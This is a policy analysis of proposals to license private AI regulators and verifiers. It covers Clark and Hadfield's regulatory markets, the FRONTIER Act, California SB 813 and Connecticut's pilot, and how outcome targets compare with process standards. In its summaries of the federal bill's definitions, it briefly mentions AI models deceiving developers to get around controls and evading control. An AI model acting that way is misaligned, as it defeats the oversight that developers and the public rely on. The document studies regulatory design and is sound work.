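# Setting measurable outcome targets for government-licensed private AI regulators

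## How private AI regulators would be licensed and judged by results

A private AI regulator is a non-government body that the state licenses to oversee companies that build or deploy artificial intelligence. These companies are the regulator's clients and usually pay for its service. A government licensing authority grants and reviews the licence and can withdraw it. American bills and laws of 2026 include parts of this arrangement. In its strongest version, which comes from academic work, a regulator keeps its licence only if its clients meet an outcome target, a stated result in the world such as a ceiling on accidents per mile driven. The more familiar tool is a process standard, which governs how people work, including their qualifications, their test methods and the documents they keep, whatever the result.

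The academic proposal is called regulatory markets. Clark and Hadfield set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* in December 2019, when Jack Clark worked at OpenAI; he later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and regulation, now at Johns Hopkins University. Hadfield and Clark (2026) revised the proposal for a law journal in *Regulatory Markets* and sharpened its rationale. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI as fast as the technology changes. Industry standards bodies have more of that knowledge, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk a society should accept in return for efficiency. Under regulatory markets, governments therefore choose the results and leave private firms to find ways to achieve them.

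In the 2025 Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Private Governance*, Hadfield used a factory smokestack to compare three forms of regulation. Under traditional regulation, the government tells the factory which scrubber to install. Under performance-based regulation, it sets a pollution limit and lets the factory choose the equipment. A regulatory market keeps the limit but requires the factory to hire one of the independent firms that have shown the government that their approaches meet it.

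### From target to licence

Clark and Hadfield illustrated the scheme with commercial drones that use machine learning. They chose adversarial attacks as the hazard, in which someone makes small, calculated changes to a system's input so that the system misinterprets it. In a well-known example, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda led an image classifier to label it a gibbon with more than 99% confidence.

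A government agency first decides what to regulate and what result it wants. The scope might be one type of model in one type of aircraft, or any such model in any use. Clark and Hadfield think this choice matters politically, because voters, legislators and journalists may find it easier to judge an agency responsible for something familiar, such as airline safety, than one responsible for "AI safety" at large. For drones, the measured result could be how often attacks succeed in service.

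A firm that wants to regulate drones then applies for a licence and has to show the agency that its methods deliver the result. A newcomer has no clients and so no record of attacks prevented, which means that even in the purest form of the scheme, its first licence has to be based on a forecast. Clark and Hadfield allow for performance audits, case studies and reviews alongside the metric. The 2026 version separates an evaluation before licensing, of whether the regulator's system can meet the government's goals, from continuing checks on what it achieves.

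The law requires drone companies to buy regulation from a licensed firm. Each company signs a contract with the regulator it prefers, and the regulator gets its authority from that contract and from powers the government grants. The regulator can demand data, audit the client, impose fines, and test a model before the client puts it into service. It might also keep a private collection of attacks so that clients cannot prepare for the exact test.

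Once the market is running, the agency monitors the regulators rather than the drone companies. Hadfield and Clark count this as a large saving, because a government that would otherwise oversee a thousand companies might need to watch five or ten regulators, which would have their own reasons to expose a rival that cheats. A regulator that fails the agency's tests risks suspension, new conditions on its licence, or revocation.

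That last threat is believable only if other regulators can take over the clients. Clark and Hadfield therefore suggest capping market share and requiring a regulator to hand over a departing client's test sets and results. They draw this lesson from the American credit rating agencies. Financial rules had come to rely so heavily on the agencies' ratings that threatening to withdraw their approved status had little effect, and two of the ten agencies, Moody's and S&P, dominated the market. Clark and Hadfield also concede that where only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, there may be too little business to sustain several regulators. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, may be close to that point because they come from a small group of companies.

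### Metrics and principles

Hadfield and Clark allow outcomes to be either metrics or principles. A metric is a number with a threshold. For self-driving cars, a government might set a maximum accident rate or a limit on traffic congestion; for banks, a minimum level of consumer access to credit; and for drones with facial recognition, a limit on the likelihood that malicious users could get into the software. A principle is a statement that somebody must interpret, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.

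Hadfield and Clark's most developed example of a principle concerns biological weapons. The regulators here would be red-teaming companies, which attack a model to find out whether they can make it do something dangerous. The government would announce when it expected to license such companies and set a date by which every developer of frontier models must have a contract with one. It would then appoint an expert group to assess applicants against the general principle that their work must justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks cannot make a model help non-state actors produce listed bioterror toxins. The group would decide what counts as high confidence, a vulnerable model and a state-of-the-art attack, and would update those decisions as the field changed. It could give early guidance to firms planning to apply, and at first it would re-examine licence holders fairly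 often. Hadfield and Clark expect more specific requirements or metrics to supplement the principle over time.

They call this oversight by outcome, but they use "outcome" more broadly than in a road accident rate, which records things that have happened. The expert group would have no attacks to count. It would judge whether a company's testing justifies a belief about a model, which would require close examination of the company's methods. In the podcast interview, Hadfield similarly called the standards of tort law (the law of compensation for harm) outcome-based because they require companies to take reasonable precautions, though precautions are conduct rather than results. The broader use is understandable because the AI harms that most worry people have no accident rate, but it means that a government can adopt an "outcome" in this sense without being able to observe any result.

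### The claim that the licence fixes quality

Companies that choose and pay their own regulators have a reason to pick lenient ones. Hadfield and Clark respond that regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency, not on quality, which they define as the extent to which a regulator achieves public goals. This is because each regulator would have to demonstrate the mandated outcomes to get and keep its licence.

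Suppose two regulators offer their services to the same developer, and one is cheaper because it runs fewer tests. If the missing tests were useless, the developer saves money and the public loses nothing, which is the kind of innovation the scheme is meant to encourage. If the tests mattered, the cheaper regulator's clients will start to have worse outcomes, and the regulator will lose its licence, provided the authority notices. When the authority cannot notice, the developer has an incentive to take the cheaper offer, and the more thorough regulator must cut its own tests or lose its clients. Critics call this a race to the bottom, an objection that Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026).

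Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that their proposal depends on effective outcomes-based regulation of the private regulators, and that without strong oversight those regulators may compete only by lowering their standards. They cite S&P, which lost reputation after it had to withdraw erroneous ratings and recovered by rating more optimistically than its competitors. The parallel is close because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings of those bonds. They also cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which let Boeing employees carry out certification work on its behalf. Government auditors found that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work at manufacturers, had reviewed nine of them in the 2014 fiscal year. Boeing's staff were overseeing their own employer, so the case is better evidence of the risks of lax government oversight than of how independent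 regulators would behave.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theory model to study regulators' incentives. A regulator in the model can spend one unit on good tools and gain a 60% chance of catching an unsafe client, or save the unit and catch nobody. Clients see which choice it has made before deciding how careful to be. If the government pays every regulator the same amount per client, because it cannot tell good ones from bad, the careless regulator always finishes one unit ahead. The careful regulator can come out ahead if the government takes back the payment when it discovers unsafe conduct that the regulator missed. With a payment of 1.2 units, a careful regulator whose clients behave safely keeps 0.2, while a careless one whose clients behave unsafely ends up with nothing.

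These payoffs assume that the government always discovers the cases a regulator misses. On the same figures, the careless regulator earns more unless the government discovers at least five in six of those cases. A payment of two units would lower that threshold to one in two, at greater public cost. The model is a simplification, with a single type of unsafe conduct and regulators that are simply good or bad. It shows, though, that the claim about licences depends on the government having its own way of finding what regulators overlook. That method must work most of the time, or the government must pay regulators generously.

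Proponents have not always described the market in the same way. In their drone example, Clark and Hadfield suggest that regulators might publish their safety improvements relative to competitors, and that a government could reward better results with a period of exclusive access to part of the market. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the AI governance organisation Fathom, went further on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said certifiers would keep their standing by proving that the cars they certify crash less often and the chatbots they certify cause fewer problems among teenagers, and by outperforming other certifiers on these measures. Under both descriptions, regulators would compete on quality, which makes measurement harder. The authority would have to tell good regulators apart to reward the best, whereas enforcing a minimum only requires knowing whether each regulator meets it.

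### What an authority can measure

A government can judge a private regulator by the regulator's own work, its clients' conduct, or the resulting harm. Hadfield and Clark's examples include one of each, although they do not sort them this way. For drones, the government might stress-test a regulator's procedures by trying to break into the algorithms or data that those procedures protect. For banks, it might audit random samples of transactions from a regulator's clients to see how much money laundering gets through. For self-driving cars, it might track accident and congestion rates.

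A private regulator's own work is easier to inspect than its clients' conduct or the harm that results, but it is the furthest removed from what the public cares about, because a regulator can run its tests faultlessly and still be running the wrong ones. Clients' conduct is closer to the harm, and an auditor can sample it without waiting for complaints. China already sets numerical requirements for the conduct of AI systems, though it applies them directly to developers rather than through private regulators. Hadfield and Clark report that a Chinese technical standard requires a generative model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, with at least 500 questions of each kind in the test bank. The second limit matters because a model that refused everything would meet the first. Hadfield and Clark add that the effect of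 these limits on the systems' quality and cost is still unknown. Harm is hard to measure directly because it may come late, go unreported, or have causes that no regulator controls.

Targets at these levels come in several numerical forms:

- A harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could occur, as in injuries per million miles driven.
- An incident count is the plain number of events of a stated kind in a stated period, with no allowance for how much activity produced them.
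- An audit pass mark is the score that a client's system, or a regulator's own testing, must reach on a set examination, like the Chinese refusal limits.
- A probability goal is a ceiling on the estimated chance of a rare accident, for instance one in a million per year, which engineers check by modelling because they cannot observe it.

Meeting any of these targets does not show that the regulator deserves credit. If cars under one regulator have two accidents per million miles and cars under another have four, the first regulator may be better, or its clients may drive on wide suburban roads or have been careful before they hired it. Because clients choose their regulators, these differences may be systematic. Freedman's evidence has the same weakness: certified cars could crash less often even if certification did nothing, provided that more careful companies sought it. A licensing authority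 needs to know how the same clients would have fared under a different regulator, or under none. Hadfield and Clark say that a government should assess a particular regulator's contribution to excessive accidents, but they leave it to governments to develop the techniques. The problem is worst for a regulator with a single client, because its results are the same as the client's.

Existing schemes offer little experience of judging private regulators by results. Hadfield acknowledged in the 2025 interview that no industry has the full model, and the two closest cases in the 2019 paper are only partly about results. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Board, created by a 2007 act, approves the bodies that regulate lawyers and can seek to cancel an approval if a body seems likely to fail the objectives that Parliament set. But each of the older regulators is tied to a professional title,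 such as solicitor or barrister, so individual lawyers can hardly switch and the regulators barely compete. In the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which five countries accept, private auditors inspect device manufacturers. By August 2018 it had 14 auditing organisations and 2,711 participating manufacturers. Government staff check the auditors' work by observing some of the audits, and the standards themselves can be highly prescriptive. For AI, 33 experts met in Toronto in April 2024 to plan a regulatory market. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, an account of that workshop, lists clear government goals for safe AI, technical expertise and licensing systems among the things still to develop.

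The proponents' recent writing is also less strict about results than the original proposal. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, describes independent verification organizations (IVOs), the term American bills and laws of 2026 use for private bodies licensed or designated to assess AI developers. Governments would still define the outcomes, on matters from biological risk to child safety. Hadfield and Freedman give three grounds for revoking a licence: the organisation's plan proves misleading, it has lost its independence, or new technology has made its methods obsolete. They do not include failure to achieve the outcomes, so an organisation with an honest plan, independent staff and up-to-date methods could keep its licence while its clients went on causing harm.

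## What American bills and laws of 2026 ask of licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified failed a stated standard, with one exception. The standard is that a model's benefits must outweigh its risk of catastrophe, but the bill gives no unit, number or method for measuring either. Hadfield and Freedman did not include poor results among their grounds for revoking a licence.

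Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It is a stand-alone version of part of the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Two states have passed laws on IVOs. California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot programme.

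| | FRONTIER Act | California SB 813 | Connecticut pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill before two House committees | Law | Law, running from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 |
| Licensing authority | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Who must hire an IVO | The largest frontier developers | Nobody | Nobody |
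| Limit on the number of IVOs | None | None | Five |
| Harms in scope | Catastrophes | Any risk from an AI system | Harms that each IVO names in its application |
| First deadline | Licensing rules within 180 days of enactment | Criteria and procedures by 1 January 2028 | State evaluation by 31 December 2028 |

In the federal bill, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such a model would have to retain an IVO if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would face a lighter check. An outside auditor, who would not need a government licence, would report each year whether the company had followed its own published safety framework. A company could pass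 that audit by following a weak framework. The IVO would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough.

The $10 billion threshold would leave IVOs with few possible clients, which is the thin market that Clark and Hadfield worried about.

### Getting a licence

An applicant under the FRONTIER Act would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would describe the applicant's proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, how it would prescribe and check corrective action, how it would keep its methods up to date, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was "adequate to ensure" that the models the applicant assessed met the bill's standard, acceptable levels of catastrophic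 risk mitigation.

The second finding is about a result, but the evidence for it would be a document describing methods. No plan can guarantee the safety of models that do not yet exist, so an official who took "ensure" literally could not license anyone. In practice, the official would probably decide based on whether the methods looked credible. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks would advise on issuing and revoking licences. These panels resemble the expert group in Hadfield and Clark's bioterrorism example, but the bill does not require them to define the terms of the standard.

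California's criteria concern the organisation rather than its effects. The Government Operations Agency must consider at least four things:

- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind the assessment;
- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise;
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest;
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses.

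An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but it may not accept a fee that depends on what it finds. The agency must also consider existing standards from government bodies, auditing organisations and other experts, and it must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The four criteria are a minimum, so the agency could add one about results, but the law does not require it to. Under the law as written, an organisation could qualify without evidence that its work had ever prevented harm. Lawmakers may have preferred criteria that an official can check from documents.

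Connecticut comes closest to asking for outcome targets at the application stage. An applicant must describe the harms its programme is meant to prevent. For each risk, it must propose a definition of the acceptable level, metrics, target levels with their data sources, and a protocol for determining whether verified models continue to meet the targets. An organisation that wanted to verify companion chatbots might propose a ceiling on hospital admissions for self-harm per million users and explain where the admissions data would come from. It could instead propose a pass rate on a set of test conversations, because the act does not require the metrics to measure real-world harm.

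### What verified models would have to achieve

The federal standard is risk mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The definition suggests a comparison of expected values, though it does not prescribe one. On that reading, a model meets the standard if

B > p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

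where B is the expected benefit, each p is the probability of one kind of catastrophe, and each L is the loss it would cause.

Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and the only catastrophe it might cause would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 3%, an expected loss of $30 billion. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree by that much about an event that has never happened, and both could defend their verdicts. The acceptable risk also rises in proportion to the model's benefits, so the same safeguards might be acceptable in one product and unacceptable in another.

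The definition leaves open several choices that would change the answer, including whether a developer's profits count as benefits, over what period an assessor should add them up, and whether the comparison is with a world without the model or one in which customers use a competitor's. It also gives no exchange rate between lives and money.

The bill's only numbers on harm concern its size. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given publicly unavailable help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The bill sets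 no limit on how likely such an event may be. Its thresholds also exclude smaller harms, so ten separate incidents that each injured 40 people would not count as a catastrophe, even though they hurt 400 people in all.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, calls the standard "the benchmark for IVO assessment". In AI research a benchmark is usually a fixed set of tests with a score, whereas this standard requires a judgement about two forecasts. That judgement is also only loosely connected to whether a catastrophe happens. A model could fail the standard without causing a catastrophe, if an assessor concluded that its safeguards were too weak for the risk, or meet the standard and then contribute to one, because events with a 1% chance sometimes happen.

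The Under Secretary would have to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for assessments. These could make the standard more precise by including numerical limits or a common method for estimating benefits, but the bill requires neither. Since each applicant would propose its own metrics, two licensed IVOs could measure the same standard differently.

Connecticut's act has applicants write their own metrics, which may well be precise. The department can reject an applicant whose targets are lax, but the act sets no harm rate or other minimum that every IVO must meet, and it does not tell the department how to choose among applications. An applicant that set itself an easy target would be more likely to meet it, and its verification might be easier to sell to AI companies. Fathom, which campaigns for the IVO model, described the law differently in its announcement, writing that the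 state sets outcome-based safety goals. In the same release, Hadfield described the approach as one in which government sets the safety outcomes.

An earlier version of Connecticut's pilot gave the state a larger part in writing the terms. The state enacted it in May 2026 as section 33 of a wider AI law, Public Act 26-15. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* describes the law's other provisions. Under section 33, according to the legislature's research office, OLR (2026), the commissioner of consumer protection would sign a memorandum of understanding with each IVO, defining the harms to be prevented and setting minimum standards for verification and auditing. Public Act 26-100 repealed and replaced the section. The new version is "substantially similar", according to a later analysis by OLR (2026), but it has no memorandum, and each IVO sets its own minimum standards.

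SB 813 does not specify any result that verified models must achieve. GovBuddy's summary does not match the law and appears to describe an earlier draft, in which a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission would have designated IVOs to assess plans for reducing AI risks. The IVOs would have reported each year on whether existing mitigation measures were adequate. The final law has no commission and limits the annual reports to an IVO's own methods, governance and funding. The summary mentions no harm target either, but the dropped duty to report on whether safeguards worked was closer to a required result than anything in the final law.

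### Losing a licence

The FRONTIER Act lists six findings that would oblige the Under Secretary to revoke a licence. Five concern the IVO's conduct or methods: a misleading plan, a serious departure from the plan, a loss of independence, obsolete methods, and a breach of its duties under the bill. These five cover all three grounds in Hadfield and Freedman's essay. The sixth concerns results and applies if models the IVO verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation.

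An IVO could avoid losing its licence on this last ground by proving that it reported the failure and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry them out. Suppose an IVO warns that a model's safeguards against requests for help with bioweapons are too weak and recommends a sufficient fix. The IVO keeps its licence if the safeguards fail because the developer ignored the advice, but loses it if the developer followed the advice and the model still fails.

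This exception addresses part of the problem of credit and blame by separating an IVO's failures from those of a client that ignored its recommendations. It also gives IVOs a reason to recommend more than their clients are likely to do, so that an ignored warning is on file if a model fails. Another provision limits this tactic. After each assessment, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO then has seven days to give the developer a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. An IVO that approved the response would have trouble later blaming the developer for carrying it out.

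Because revocation would be compulsory, an Under Secretary who feared losing one of only two or three IVOs could avoid it by declining to find a breach of the standard. That refusal would be easy to defend because the standard is vague. A numerical limit would leave less discretion, provided the authority could measure performance against it.

The licence matters more because the bill removes most other sanctions. A licensed IVO would be immune from suit under federal and state law for losses that result when a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed materialises. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the injured person would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had complied with its obligations and the applicable rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct as a matter of law. Owners of destroyed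 property could not sue it for their losses. The section's civil penalties apply to developers, so the main risk to an IVO that did careless work would be losing its licence. Because the bill protects IVOs from most such lawsuits, it relies heavily on the authority's ability to recognise failure.

Under Connecticut's act, the commissioner may suspend or revoke an IVO's approval if a model it verified has caused the type of harm that its programme was supposed to prevent, and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods, standards or processes. This rule is easier to apply than the federal standard because it responds to an event rather than an estimate of risk. But a widely used chatbot is likely to be involved in some harm however good its verifier is, so most cases will depend on whether the methods were deficient. The harm therefore serves mainly as a reason to open an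 inquiry into how the IVO works.

The commissioner can also act if an IVO's process is ineffective or misleading, for example because the IVO did not check models against its own metrics and target levels. The act does not list missed targets as a ground for action. A commissioner could treat repeated misses as a sign that the process was ineffective, or use a general power to revoke approval in the public interest, but the act leaves both to the commissioner's discretion.

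California's agency must write procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation. The procedures must take account of departures from appropriate standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Only the last ground leaves room to consider outcomes. If one IVO's clients had far more accidents than other IVOs' clients, the agency might doubt that IVO's competence, although the law refers to the IVO's conduct rather than its clients' record.

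Losing a designation would also have smaller consequences in California than under the federal bill. The law does not require any company to engage an IVO or undergo an audit before it develops or deploys an AI system. An IVO cannot order a company to change anything, and the state must publish a statement that its criteria do not endorse any model. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed the law's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The scheme is closer to the accreditation of auditors than to Hadfield and Clark's licensed regulators.

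### What the authorities would find out

The federal bill has the most demanding reporting requirements. An IVO would send an assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It would have seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and 72 hours to refer a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict the model. Developers would have 72 hours to report four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), loss of control over a model, deception by a model to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, and harm from a catastrophe.

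The Under Secretary would therefore have a list of each developer's incidents and would know which IVO had assessed that developer. The bill does not use that list in licensing. The Under Secretary would send Congress only anonymised and combined information about incidents, so the public could not compare IVOs by their clients' incident records.

The government would also have some ability to check an IVO's work, which the model by Bova and colleagues suggests it needs. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. Much would depend on how often officials used this power and whether they gave the work to a different IVO, and the bill specifies neither. The bill also requires the Comptroller General, who heads the congressional audit office, to report each year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entry and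 their independence from the industry. The reports would not have to cover whether developers' safeguards had improved.

California's authority would receive much less information. An IVO must report each year on its standards and methods, on changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence, and on changes to its application. It does not have to report how many systems it audited, how many failed, or what harm any of them later caused. The authority could not calculate a harm rate from the required information, which covers neither harms nor exposure.

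Connecticut's IVOs must share data with the department and submit an annual report. The department must evaluate the whole pilot with the Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy at the University of Connecticut, which will design the evaluation. The criteria may include whether the pilot reached its target levels of harm prevention, how many companies took part, and what happened to innovation and economic growth. Because these criteria are optional, the institute could leave out the harm targets.

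A second difficulty is that the evaluation is due by 31 December 2028, only fifteen months after the law takes effect. In that time the department has to approve IVOs, and the IVOs have to find volunteers, verify their models and collect data on what happens afterwards. The repealed version had the same deadline but would have started three months earlier. Serious harms that are rare or slow to appear will probably be missing from the data, however good the verifiers are.

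Public Act 26-100 also does not require the evaluation of its AI pilot to compare verified models with unverified ones, or to account for differences between companies that volunteer and those that don't. For a separate pilot on fire inspections of residential buildings, the same act calls for comparisons with each town's record before the pilot and, where practicable, with similar towns outside it.

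### Where the legislation stands

Virginia has so far chosen only to study IVOs. According to Fathom, Governor Abigail Spanberger signed two bills in April 2026, SB 384 and HB 797, asking the state's Technology and Science Commission to examine them.

The federal bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, independent verification and incident reporting. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kinds of law the bill targets. SB 813 and the Connecticut pilot would probably survive because neither imposes obligations on developers, but states could not make verification of catastrophic risks compulsory. States could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI without developing it.

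As of September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after the House referred it to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee on the day it was introduced. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins, so a member would have to reintroduce this one if it is not enacted by then.

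## Outcome standards compared with process standards

The criteria for verifiers in the American bills and laws of 2026 mostly concern their plans, staff and independence. Regulators of food, buildings and chemical plants have long had to choose between such rules and rules about results, and their experience helps explain when a government can rely on results.

### Three kinds of standard

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by whether they control an organisation's planning, its work, or the effects of that work on other people. A prescriptive standard controls the work by requiring a particular device, method or step. A management-based standard controls the planning by requiring the firm to analyse its hazards, write procedures of its own choosing to deal with them, keep records and correct mistakes. An outcome standard, which most writers call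 performance-based regulation, controls the effects. Prescriptive and management-based standards are both process standards.

People often confuse these labels. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) notes that management-based rules are sometimes called "performance-based". The essay describes a study by the US National Academies that instead classifies rules by whether they require means or ends, and whether they address one component of a problem or the whole of it. A rule requiring that people can get out of a building within a set time specifies an end, but a narrow one. "Avoid a transportation accident", an example from Cary Coglianese's slides on the study, covers the whole problem.

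The table illustrates all three kinds with software that screens job applications. In this example, the government wants to stop the software from rejecting qualified women more often than qualified men.

| | Rule for the employer | Licence condition for the private regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Remove names and photographs before the software scores an application | Test each client's software every quarter with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex |
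| Management-based | Identify where the software could disadvantage women, write a plan to prevent it, and revise the plan every year | Run a written programme for finding bias at clients, training assessors and following up problems |
| Outcome | Pass qualified women through the first screening at nearly the same rate as qualified men | Keep the average gap between those rates, across all clients, below a set limit |

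An employer could follow the prescriptive rule and still discriminate, since software can infer an applicant's sex from a women's college or sports team listed on the application. An employer could also write a careful plan that overlooked these clues. The outcome rule would catch both failures if someone compared how many men and women passed.

A private regulator and its clients can be held to different kinds of standards. Hadfield and Clark expect that a private regulator licensed on outcomes might still give its clients written requirements and penalise violations. A private regulator could also hold every client to an outcome standard while its own licence depends on its staff's qualifications. New Zealand tried something close to that in its building industry.

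Outcome standards also vary in precision. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004), a summary of a 2002 workshop of officials and academics, gives the example of vegetation beside railway tracks. A loose standard requires that the vegetation not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, while a tight one requires that it stay at least three feet from the track. The tight standard is easier to check, but three feet may be the wrong distance. Hadfield and Clark's suggested ban on hiring practices with an "unjustifiable disparate impact" on protected groups is a loose standard, whereas a limit on the gap in pass rates between groups is a tight one.

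### Three conditions for relying on outcomes

The workshop's participants thought that outcome standards work well when authorities can measure, evaluate and verify actual performance. Coglianese and Lazer's account of meat inspection points to two further conditions. An authority must be able to trace a result to the firm responsible, and must learn of the result in time to prevent intolerable harm.

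The outcomes of screening software are relatively easy to measure because the software can record every application and decision, although an authority also needs to know which applicants were qualified. Crashes by self-driving cars leave evidence such as damage, injuries and insurance claims. A chatbot that encourages self-harm leaves less evidence, since the harm happens away from the conversation and a hospital may never learn that the patient used a chatbot. An authority cannot measure a catastrophe such as an AI-assisted biological attack until one happens, so it has to rely on a prediction. Workshop participants warned that models of rare events cannot simulate every scenario and depend on assumptions about behaviour, such as how people react to a fire alarm. One participant feared "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms interpret their own models and data too favourably.

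Outcomes that are easy to measure can still be hard to attribute. Meat inspectors can test for bacteria, but investigators struggle to trace an illness back to one processing plant, which weakens each plant's incentive to be careful. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the US Department of Agriculture's limits on Salmonella exceeded its authority, because the tests partly measured bacteria already on the meat when it reached the plant. An employer could raise the same complaint if an authority judged its hiring software by the number of women hired, since few women might have applied. The authority could largely avoid that problem by looking only at what the software did with the applications it received. Attribution would be harder after a biological attack, because the attackers might have used several models as well as textbooks, and each model's private regulator could blame the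 others.

The sharpest difference between common and catastrophic harms is timing. Perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before laboratory results arrive, so Coglianese and Lazer consider testing inadequate as the main safeguard. Biased screening of job applicants would show up within a few months, and the employer could then reconsider those it had wrongly rejected. A car company can withdraw a faulty system after its first crashes, though this does not help the people already hurt. With a catastrophe, the first measured failure is the event the scheme was supposed to prevent.

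### New Zealand's leaking buildings

New Zealand's performance-based building code came into force on 1 January 1993, replacing prescriptive rules. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* reports that the government hoped for more innovation and efficiency in the building sector. Builders could use any method that met the code's broad objectives. A new Building Industry Authority approved private certifiers, who competed with local councils to check compliance, and the councils had to accept the private certificates. The law did not specify any inspections during construction.

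From the mid-1990s, water began leaking into buildings with newer types of exterior cladding, many of them apartment blocks and expensive houses. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May 2004) explains that councils and certifiers could not judge whether the unfamiliar cladding would work and had little guidance. Developers could choose where to build and whether to use a council or a private certifier. May concludes that approval standards for such designs fell in a race to the bottom.

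Estimates of the damage vary widely. May cites press and other reports suggesting that the leaks affected up to 18,000 homes. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports that PricewaterhouseCoopers put the financial liability at NZ$11.3 billion. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* gives that figure as the lowest estimate, equal to 6% of annual GDP. The highest, NZ$33 billion, assumes that 110,000 dwellings cost an average of $300,000 to repair or replace.

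May argues that the outcome standard did not cause the leaks. Similar cladding failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive rules, but officials there reacted sooner. Vancouver banned the cladding method until Canada had updated its code, while in New Zealand the problem grew for years before the government acted. The thesis *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* reports that two official inquiries still endorsed the performance-based approach, and that the replacement system adopted in 2004 was also performance-based, though more conservative.

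May's defence of outcome standards is persuasive, but the case is still discouraging for private AI regulators because their role would closely resemble the certifiers'. A certifier approved a new building on a prediction that its walls would stay dry. May describes no review of how well a certifier's earlier buildings had lasted, so certifiers themselves appear to have been approved on the basis of process. Leaks were appearing from the mid-1990s, and a register matching each one to the certifier who had approved the building might have warned the authority years before the scandal reached the newspapers in 2002. Market pressure did eventually affect certifiers, when insurers stopped covering them and many had to close because they needed insurance to operate. By then the buildings were already damaged, and the loss of cover seems to have hit certifiers in general rather than just the careless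 ones.

### Evidence on management-based standards

Researchers have little evidence on whether outcome standards work better than the alternatives. Coglianese and colleagues asked workshop participants and an international mailing list for systematic comparisons and searched the academic literature, but found none. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, still described the reasons for using such standards as "largely theoretical and conjectural".

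The evidence for management-based standards is somewhat better. In the late 1990s the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points where contamination could enter, set limits at each point and monitor them. Coglianese and Lazer report that Salmonella then became about 10% to 60% less common in the department's samples, depending on the product. Combined infections from seven major food-borne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Yet the department closely examined 47 plants in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, mostly incomplete hazard analyses. Plants may have become cleaner without complying fully, or something other than the rule may have caused part of the improvement. The figures only compare results before and after the rule, without a comparison group of unregulated plants.

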